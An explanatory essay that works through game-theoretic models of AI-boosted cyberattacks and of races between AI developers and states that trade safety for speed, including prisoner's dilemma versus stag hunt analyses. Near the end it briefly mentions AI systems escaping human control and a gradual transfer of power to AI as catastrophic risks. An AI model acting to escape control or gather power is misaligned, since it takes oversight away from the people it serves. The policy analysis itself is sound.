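Faster attackers can cause outages even in systems they never attack, because they push organisations to install patches with less testing. Suppose that a patch tested for t days has a 10% / (1 + t) chance of breaking something, and that attackers have a 0.1% chance of getting in on each day of delay. If an outage and an intrusion are equally harmful, the organisation does best to test for nine days. It then faces a 1% chance of an outage and a 0.9% chance of an intrusion. Now suppose that AI makes attackers four times as likely to get in on any given day. The best testing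 period drops to four days, the chance of an outage doubles to 2%, and the chance of an intrusion rises to 1.6% despite the shorter delay.

Nagaraj and Lee add that one bad update can act as a common shock. Organisations that install it at the same time can fail together, much like traders that rely on the same model.

### Which side gains more

David Chismon, a senior official at the British agency, argued in September that AI helps attackers more for now. Defenders, he said in a passage Martin quotes, "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attack either works or it doesn't, and automated tools handle such a clear signal well. Defenders have no equivalent, since a quiet week may mean that the defences held or that nobody tried them. Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. An attacker whose attempt fails can try again, while a defender works on live systems,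 where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive step and take responsibility for it.

Thorough searching helps attackers too. If an organisation has 100 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of having a forgotten weakness, a human intruder with time to check five of them would find one about 5% of the time. An agent that checks all 100 would find at least one 63% of the time.

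But the defender can run the same search, and has permission to see everything. If the defender cuts the chance of a weakness in each system to 0.1%, the agent's chance of success falls below 10%. A repaired flaw stays repaired, so the attacker has to find another. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that made it dangerous.

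Joyce's comparison depends on how fast the brush grows back, which here means how fast developers add new flaws. Suppose they add 100 a month to the software in use, and defenders find and repair 2% of all flaws each month. The total settles at 5,000. If AI raises the repair rate to 10%, the total falls towards 1,000, but it takes about seven months to get halfway there, and attackers have better tools in the meantime. If AI-assisted programming also doubled the number of new flaws, the total would settle at 2,000. Defenders would still gain in the long run, provided that organisations install the repairs. Many do not, as shown by the British agency's finding that attackers are mostly using old weaknesses.

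For the near future, then, Chismon's case is stronger, at least for organisations that neglect the basics. In the longer term, much depends on the kind of defence that organisations pay for. Nagaraj and Lee model attackers and defenders whose capabilities grow together, and distinguish detection from structural prevention. Detection becomes less effective as attackers improve, so defenders have to keep spending to restore it. Removing a dangerous function from a system protects it against every later attacker, however capable. But intrusions spread, so prevention also benefits an organisation's partners and customers. Because of this externality, organisations in the model spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall is larger when intrusions can spread further.

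## Why rivals trade safety for speed

Arms races cost money, but rivals that are building something dangerous can also sacrifice safety for speed, for instance by testing less or by moving people and computing power from safety research to development. The rival that speeds up gets the whole benefit of being ahead but shares the extra danger with others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model of this choice.

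### How much safety a lead can buy

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

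A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team has two options:

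- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, so this is worth s × (1 − e).
- It can overtake. To make up for its lower capability, it has to choose a safety just below s − d, so this is worth almost s − d.

Overtaking is the better option if s − d is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > d / e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as d / e, or choose total safety if d / e is more than 1. If it took more precautions, the other team would cut its own precautions and win.

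With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 0.6 and the risk drops to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the same lead is enough for total safety.

In this version the leader always wins, so all the risk comes from the precautions it gives up to stay ahead. This can leave both teams worse off. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.6 and the other team's is 0.3. If the leader took every precaution and the other team let it win, the leader would get 1 and the other team 0.5. But the other team could then overtake with a safety level just below 0.7, which would be worth more to it than 0.5, so the leader can't count on it to hold back.

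An enmity of 1 is extreme, since few companies would find a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe that also destroyed them. But when two teams are exactly level, the winner in the model takes no precautions at all, however small the enmity, because the slightest cut in safety is certain to win the race.

### Adding luck

In real research, the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two states racing for a dangerous military technology and made the outcome partly a matter of luck. A state whose score is higher by k wins with probability

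1 / (1 + exp(−m × k)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0, each side has an even chance of winning, and at m = 6, a side with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Two equally capable states are in equilibrium when the gain from a small cut in safety equals the loss. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a state's chance of winning by m × ε / 4. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level, so the state gains m × ε × s × e / 4. But the cut also makes the state less likely to succeed when it wins, which happens half the time, so it loses ε / 2. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2 / (m × e).

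With an enmity of 1, safety is total up to m = 2, then falls to 0.33 at m = 6 and 0.10 at m = 20. With an enmity of 0.1, safety is still total at m = 20. A close race between mildly hostile rivals is therefore dangerous only if tiny leads decide it.

Decisiveness can rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this knowledge made effort produce results more predictably and shifted the American project from safety towards speed. In 1945 some of the project's physicists still worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, despite reassuring calculations, but the project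 went ahead with it.

### More teams and better information

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the second-best team tends to be closer to the best. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average disaster risk of 67% with two teams, 83% with five and 91% with ten, if capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities. More teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. The risk may fall only slightly in this case. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 4, it falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

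Their most surprising result concerns information. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| Capabilities | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell when cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. When teams also know each other's capability, the danger is greatest in a close race. If capabilities vary a lot, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so publishing capabilities can do harm when enmity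 is high.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that luck weakens this conclusion. Two rivals that learn each other's strength may discover that they are far apart and ease off, or that they are closely matched and cut corners on safety. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the danger from close races outweighs the benefit of easing off only when m is above 6. Below that, rivals that know each other's capabilities are safer than rivals that know only their own. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt had helped to start the American bomb project, but he said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail.

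The paper's other historical cases fit the theory less well. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, while it had 40 itself. Better information might have slowed this race, but the danger came more from the size of the arsenals than from skipped precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also picked one case for each combination of a small or large gap with secret or public capabilities, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

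In all these calculations, only the winner's safety matters. In practice, several rivals may run dangerous tests during the race. When the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for states that know nothing about their capabilities gives 45% less safety at an enmity of 0.9, unless the states were already at maximum safety. This is because a state that takes more care also makes its rival's victory safer, and it has little wish to give up speed for that.

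### Racing for something with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

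Tullock's contest, in which total spending to win a prize rises with the number of rivals, shows roughly why rivals trade safety for speed. Suppose that equal firms share 100 units of resources, the prize is worth 100, and a firm values a unit spent on safety as much as a unit of cash. Two firms then leave 50 units for safety together, five leave 20 and ten leave 10. In a crowded field, each firm holds a small part of the prize and can take the rest from others, so it spends a larger share of its budget on competing.

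Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that achieves it only below a critical market size. Above that size, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a disaster whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026, an account from the public policy school where two of the three economists work).

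Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 100, and that otherwise the winner gains 100. A firm with no rivals would expect 40 − 60 = −20 from building AGI, so it would not build it. But if a rival is building AGI, a firm expects −60 if it stays out and 20 − 60 = −40 if it joins with an even chance of winning. Both firms therefore build AGI and expect −40 each, when they could have had 0 if neither had built it. Fragmentation can create this situation by leading firms to move resources out of safety, which can raise the chance of disaster above 50%, the point at which the expected value of AGI turns negative.

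*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from similar reasoning, arguing that a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone. According to the paper, a shared catastrophe appears in every player's payoffs and therefore cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In the example, joining leaves a firm 20 better off than staying out, whether a disaster would reduce its payoff by 100 or 1,000.

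This depends on the firm's entry not changing the chance of disaster. If joining raises that chance from 60% to 70%, the firm expects 15 − 70 = −55 by joining and −60 by staying out, so it still joins. But if it would lose 1,000 in a disaster, it expects −685 by joining and −600 by staying out, so it stays out. A company has this selfish reason to hold back only if it believes its entry adds to the danger, and the reason grows with the size of the disaster.

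More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has room to work on both safety and speed. Cutting every company's budget therefore won't reliably make a race safer.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

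In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to measure how much faster companies race than they would under a common rule. Gan models three identical companies during a "takeoff", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses how much to put into making AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

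The risk of a catastrophe each month depends on how capable the AI is and how fast it is improving, and it falls as safety research accumulates. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Half of the industry's value is a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a company's odds of winning it. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies those odds by about 2.5.

| | Share of computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
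|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each also counts the harm it could do to the others | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They do not compete for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule maximises their joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after 69 months it has grown about 2,900-fold. A share of 0.06% is then more than all the computing power a company had at the start, so even a share that small is not a complete halt.

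Racing companies accept less delay than they would under a common rule. A racing company that takes an extra month loses 0.25% of its expected value because the payoff comes later, and about 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. It also counts only its own third of the reduction in the industry's cumulative hazard, so it accepts the month only if that hazard falls by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, the delay doesn't change any company's odds and the companies count the whole reduction, so they accept any month that lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 points.

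The share of the extra risk due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first, the contest or companies' disregard for harm to others. Ending the contest while companies still ignore that harm removes 63 of the 69 points of extra risk, or 91%. If companies already count the harm, ending the contest removes only 39% of the 69 points. The average of the two results is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every private reason to hurry, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

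Much of the racing result is assumed. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the sensitivity of the contest so that companies would choose the 50% research share that goes with those figures. Halving that sensitivity cuts the research share to 8% and the risk to 49%. Doubling it raises the share to 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk to 81%. The model is therefore not evidence that companies race, or that they race this fast. Gan also acknowledges that the contest makes up 94% of the extra hurdle largely because the fitting assigns to it whatever the other forces leave unexplained.

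The common-rule result doesn't depend on the sensitivity of the contest, so it isn't a product of the fitting. But it relies on a judgment that a year's pause at the start would let safety research cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If extra time brought no progress on safety, delay would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. The modeled companies are also unusually patient and don't consider customer revenue. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the takeoff would last 30 months and the risk would be 47%.

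The contest explains less of the gap when the starting risk is lower. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average instead of 65%. If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and the neglect of harm to others are enough to push research above 50% without any contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though they do not ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff. If the risk is that low, the contest for the prize is no longer the main explanation for fast research.

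The number of companies has a large effect. Two companies put 11% of their computing into capability research and face a 53% risk, while four put in 95%, the maximum allowed, and face an 81% risk. In this model, every company keeps its own computing power as others enter, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. The two models reach a similar conclusion despite these different assumptions.

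Requiring safety work can push companies to do more capability research, which cancels part of the benefit. If every company had to put 25% of its computing into safety, each would raise its capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. If they also had a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1%. An agreement that covers audits but not speed, like the White House accord of September 2026, leaves the incentive to increase capability research in place.

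### An experiment on falling behind

People in an actual race may not behave like the players in these models. In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reported on 338 people who played a race online in pairs. Each player ran a company, and in every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself:

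| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

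Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, and those who avoided risk in a separate test were no more careful in the race. The payoffs may explain why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose Safe, each gets 9 from the rounds and 50 from the tied prize. A player who switches to Unsafe once gets about 110 instead of 59, and the chance of a setback is only 10% even when the maximum is 90%.

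Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices, and the clearest was that players responded to each other. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant without players' first moves (p = 0.11). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The analysis was also unplanned, so the finding about falling behind needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

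In theory, falling behind does not always lead to more risk-taking. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model, a state that is behind holds back a risky technology until it has caught up, provided that its rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite another model in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. The experiment did not vary hostility, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

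The experiment also left out the shared hazard, since a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. When the maximum risk was 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe had a slightly higher expected payoff than two who always chose Safe (61 against 59). All versions had the same competitive structure, so the experiment does not show how people would have behaved without a rival.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which players tend to adopt strategies that earn more and sometimes switch at random. One strategy always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. Two others copy the rival's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When selection is strong, always playing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, starting with Unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying does best at 90%.

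If two copiers begin with the same choice, whether Safe or Unsafe, they repeat it for the whole race because each does what the other did. Copying fits the finding that players responded to their rivals, but none of the four strategies takes account of who is ahead, so the model can't explain an effect of falling behind. The model also matches the experiment best when selection is weak and random switching is common, which means much of the behaviour remains unexplained.

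### Waiting for a rival's mistake

Competition can also make firms more cautious, because a firm that waits can learn from what happens to its rival. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a product now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one. Private tests catch only some unsafe products. A firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows.

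Suppose that the two products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and that there is a 60% chance that they are unsafe. The whole market is worth 1 per period, and an unsafe product sold to the whole market costs 1 in liability. The paper's formulas then give these expected profits for a firm:

| | Early firm keeps 90% of the market, tests catch 90% of unsafe products | Early firm keeps 55%, tests catch 80% |
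|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| It releases, the rival waits | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| It waits, the rival releases | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Both wait | 0.14 | 0.09 |

When being early is worth 90% of the market, a firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. So both release and get 0.10 each, though they would have got 0.14 each if both had waited. When being early is worth little, waiting is always better, because a firm that waits learns from its rival's release whether the product is safe, without taking the risk itself. So both wait and get 0.09 each, slightly less than the 0.10 they would have got if both had released.

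In between, there can be two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release early, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute early releases in this case to fear of missing out.

Firms are more likely to rush when releasing early brings a larger advantage. As the danger grows, they stop rushing and each waits for the other to release first. If the danger is high enough, neither would release early even if they were cooperating. The more similar the products are, the more a firm can learn from its rival's experience, which encourages waiting. But similarity also makes it more likely that both products are safe and that the firms will have to share the market later, which makes an early lead more valuable. When private tests leave little to learn from the rival, similarity encourages a rush.

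When the two firms release products early less often than would be best for them, they lose, but others may not. If an unsafe product would do great harm to society and the firms would bear only a small part of it, the public is usually better off when both wait. Each firm's wish to let the other go first then protects people who have no say in the decision.

The mechanism requires a failure that people can observe and recover from. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage, which is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a driverless car with a faulty sensor. In Gan's model, the first catastrophe destroys all the companies, so none of them can learn from it. Rivals could still learn something about a larger danger from smaller accidents and near misses, but only if the company involved disclosed them or could not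 keep them secret.

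## Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Rivals in a dangerous race could also agree not to build the technology. Many people in the AI industry and in Washington think this is hopeless, because they see the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which building is the best choice whatever the rival does. Whether they are right depends on how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, and what each side expects the other to do.

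### The case for racing

The case for racing has four premises:

- The winner gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.
- The rival will not stop.
- Losing to that rival would be worse than running a risk of disaster that both sides share.
- Nobody could enforce an agreement to stop.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2024. He expected AI to speed up AI research so much that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). He thought a treaty would be unstable because either side could break out of it too easily.

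Hunter Ash, quoted in the same post, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and if its enemy fires first, it can fire back. Ash thinks building AGI is the same act as using it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

In October 2025, prominent researchers called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost every kind of thinking. Shortly afterwards, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the Chinese company Alibaba as evidence that China will not stop (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

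The premise about enforcement matters less than it seems to. An agreement needs strong enforcement if each side would want to cheat while the other complies, but if neither would, it mainly needs each side to believe that the other will comply. So the main question is whether a side that expects its rival to stop building would still want to build.

### A payoff table for the race

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, written by a philosophy teacher, models the race with four quantities. The winner gains W and the loser loses L. If either side builds AI, there is a probability q of a disaster, in which each side loses D. If neither builds, nothing changes. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows side A's expected payoffs against its rival, B.

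| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0 | −(1 − q)L − qD |
| A builds | (1 − q)W − qD | (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD |

If B pauses, building pays A only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which simplifies to

q < W / (W + D).

If B builds, A does better by building too, however large the danger. A risks disaster either way, but building gives it an even chance of winning instead of a certain loss.

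Suppose W and L are both 10 and D is 90, so that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is then 10 / 100, or 10%. A's expected payoffs on either side of it are:

| A | B | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Builds | −4.5 | −18 |
| Pauses | Builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Building is better whatever B does, so both sides build and get −4.5, though both would prefer 0.

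At 20% the game is a stag hunt, in which each player's best choice is to do what the other does. The name comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Both pausing and both building are now Nash equilibria, and both sides prefer the one in which they both pause. The two firms that each expected −40 from building AGI were also in a stag hunt, since neither would have built it if the other had stayed out.

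The threshold does not depend on L, the loss from losing the race, because that loss gives A no reason to build if B has really stopped. Ash's figure of more than 50% is therefore right only for someone who thinks a disaster would be less bad than victory would be good. If a disaster would be exactly as bad as victory would be good, the threshold is 50%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

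Ash's contrast with nuclear weapons also supports a pause. Building nuclear weapons is roughly a prisoner's dilemma, because a side gains by being the only one to have them and both waste money if both build. Firing them is closer to a stag hunt, because the side that fires first suffers retaliation. If building AGI and using it are the same act, the danger that discourages a country from firing nuclear weapons also applies to building AGI.

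Below the threshold, the race may not be a dilemma. If AI's medical and economic benefits were so large that even the loser would gain 5, both sides would prefer a race to a mutual pause when q is below about 7.7%. Some defenders of racing seem to have this argument in mind, which is different from the claim that both sides would like to stop but can't.

### How sure a side has to be

A stag hunt can still end with both sides building, if each fears that the other will. Let t be the probability, in A's view, that B will pause. If W and L are equal, building pays A when

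q < W / (W + tD).

With D nine times W, this gives:

| A's confidence that B will pause | Building pays if q is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 75% | 13% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 0% | 100% |

At a 20% risk of disaster, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to pause too. The threshold is this low because A loses so much if it builds when B would have paused.

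L does matter here. If losing meant a loss of 30 instead of 10, A would need to be 62% confident. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is right that fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear does make the good outcome harder to reach. Monitoring can raise t by showing each side what the other is doing, so the post treats verification and assurance as the hard part.

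### The suicide region

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan compares a leader, who deploys AGI first, with a follower, who gets nothing if the leader succeeds. Both would suffer the harm from a disaster, so that harm cancels out of the comparison.

Suppose AGI costs 8 to deploy and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 90. If it works, the leader wins a prize V. Leading beats following if 0.8 × V is greater than 8, so any prize above 10 is enough. But the leader expects to come out ahead only if 0.8 × V also covers the expected loss of 18 from the disaster, which requires a prize above 32.5. When the prize is between 10 and 32.5, a range Tan calls the suicide region, players deploy even though they expect a net loss.

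If the disaster caused a loss of 180 instead of 90, the upper limit would rise to 55 and the lower limit would stay at 10, so the region gets wider as the disaster gets worse. Players would expect to lose from more of their deployments, but they would not deploy more often, because the prize that triggers deployment would be the same.

The payoff table contains the same cancellation, but only in the column where B builds, because A loses qD there whatever it does. In the column where B pauses, A loses qD only if it builds, so a greater danger gives it a stronger reason to stop. Similarly, the disaster loss drops out of the formula with t only when t = 0. Even a 10% chance that the rival would stop lowers the threshold from 100% to 53%.

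Tan acknowledges that the model assumes the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default, which no one can influence. That may be realistic for two companies a week from launch, but it is much less so for two governments with years to negotiate. Tan also argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In a stag hunt, however, an agreement can work without changing the payoffs if it changes what each side expects the other to do.

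### Careful or fast

In the table, the danger comes from building, whereas in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), it comes from rushing. In their model, exactly one of two countries will build AGI first, and each chooses a careful or an accelerated path. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c.

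Suppose the first country gets 100 and the second gets 20, and that a careful country has a 30% chance of being first against one that accelerates. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's chance by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is less than 16, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is more than 16, it is a coordination game with the same two equilibria as the stag hunt. In general, it is a prisoner's dilemma when

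(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

where x is the careful country's chance of being first, A is the first country's payoff and B is the second's.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that developing AGI carefully avoids the shared harm. A country that accelerates alone creates the whole danger itself, so it has a selfish reason not to. If careful development were almost as dangerous as fast development, c would be small, and the countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma however frightening AGI was. RAND's model doesn't include the option of a complete halt, so it can't be used to argue for one.

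In a second version, the countries earn income in each round until AGI arrives, which can mean that the game is no longer a coordination game. If c is 30, accelerating against a careful rival leaves a country 14 worse off when AGI arrives. But if AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and the countries stick to their choices until it does, an extra 1.6 of income per round is enough to make accelerating worthwhile. Similarly, a company that earns more every year from faster releases may keep racing even though it fears what will happen when the race ends.

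Roussel and colleagues also let each state choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and careful development, which carries none. They call the careful option a pause, but a state that pauses can still win. In the version where the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following results when technological uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

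| Cost of a catastrophe, C | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race, or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

In the top range, a state pauses even if its rival races, which never happens in the payoff table or in Tan's model. It pauses because it still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, there is no catastrophe. Pausing therefore cuts the overall risk from 15% to about 12%, so the loss from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when the state compares pausing with racing. If pausing meant giving up all chance of winning, this range would disappear.

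Unequal states can also settle on different choices. If the leader's capability advantage is 0.2, the leader pauses and the state behind races when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. The leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the other state sees a chance to overtake.

They argue that the world is moving towards the ranges where pausing is stable, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. This is good evidence that worry is growing, but weak evidence that decision-makers share it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the team's summary for general readers, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more to gain from racing, and says that the model does not predict a pause.

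### Whether the winner takes everything

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the payoffs that defenders of racing assume and revises them in three steps. The argument depends on the ranking of the payoffs, not their exact size.

| | Race alone | Neither races | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Allowing for catastrophic risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
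| Doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a stag hunt. The catastrophic risks do not cause this change. When both sides race, the risks lower the payoff from 2 to 1, which leaves the order of the payoffs the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not lower the payoff for racing alone, though a lone racer could also cause a disaster. If they had cut it from 4 to 2, the risk alone would have produced a stag hunt. Their conclusion instead depends on doubts about the decisive advantage and on the benefits of cooperation.

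There are substantial reasons to doubt that leading the race would give a state a decisive advantage. Such an advantage may require AI that is many steps ahead of the rival's, not just one. A state that falls behind can steal the leader's model, train its own on that model's answers, or sabotage the leader's data centres. If AI started to improve itself very quickly, one developer might pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case nobody would have the advantage.

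In the payoff table, a smaller advantage means a smaller W. If winning were worth 5 instead of 10, with D still at 90, the threshold would fall from 10% to about 5%. A smaller advantage would normally make losing less harmful as well, so each side would need less trust to pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on racing against a rival that will race whatever happens. They consider that case unrealistic, because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Tan sets t at zero, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state can raise it by its own conduct.

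### Replies from defenders of racing

A defender of racing can accept the whole table and still argue that q is low. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that company leaders' statements support a deal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it isn't zero. But if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10% is exactly the threshold for a stag hunt. A leader who puts the risk at 5% is in a stag hunt only if a disaster would be more than 19 times as bad. The decision may fall to presidents, who have not given estimates.

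One reason to doubt low estimates of q is that it covers more than AI escaping human control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other dangers: someone misusing AI that works as intended, a war to stop a rival from getting AI, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. If each of the five had an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14%. Solving the technical problem of control would remove only one of the five.

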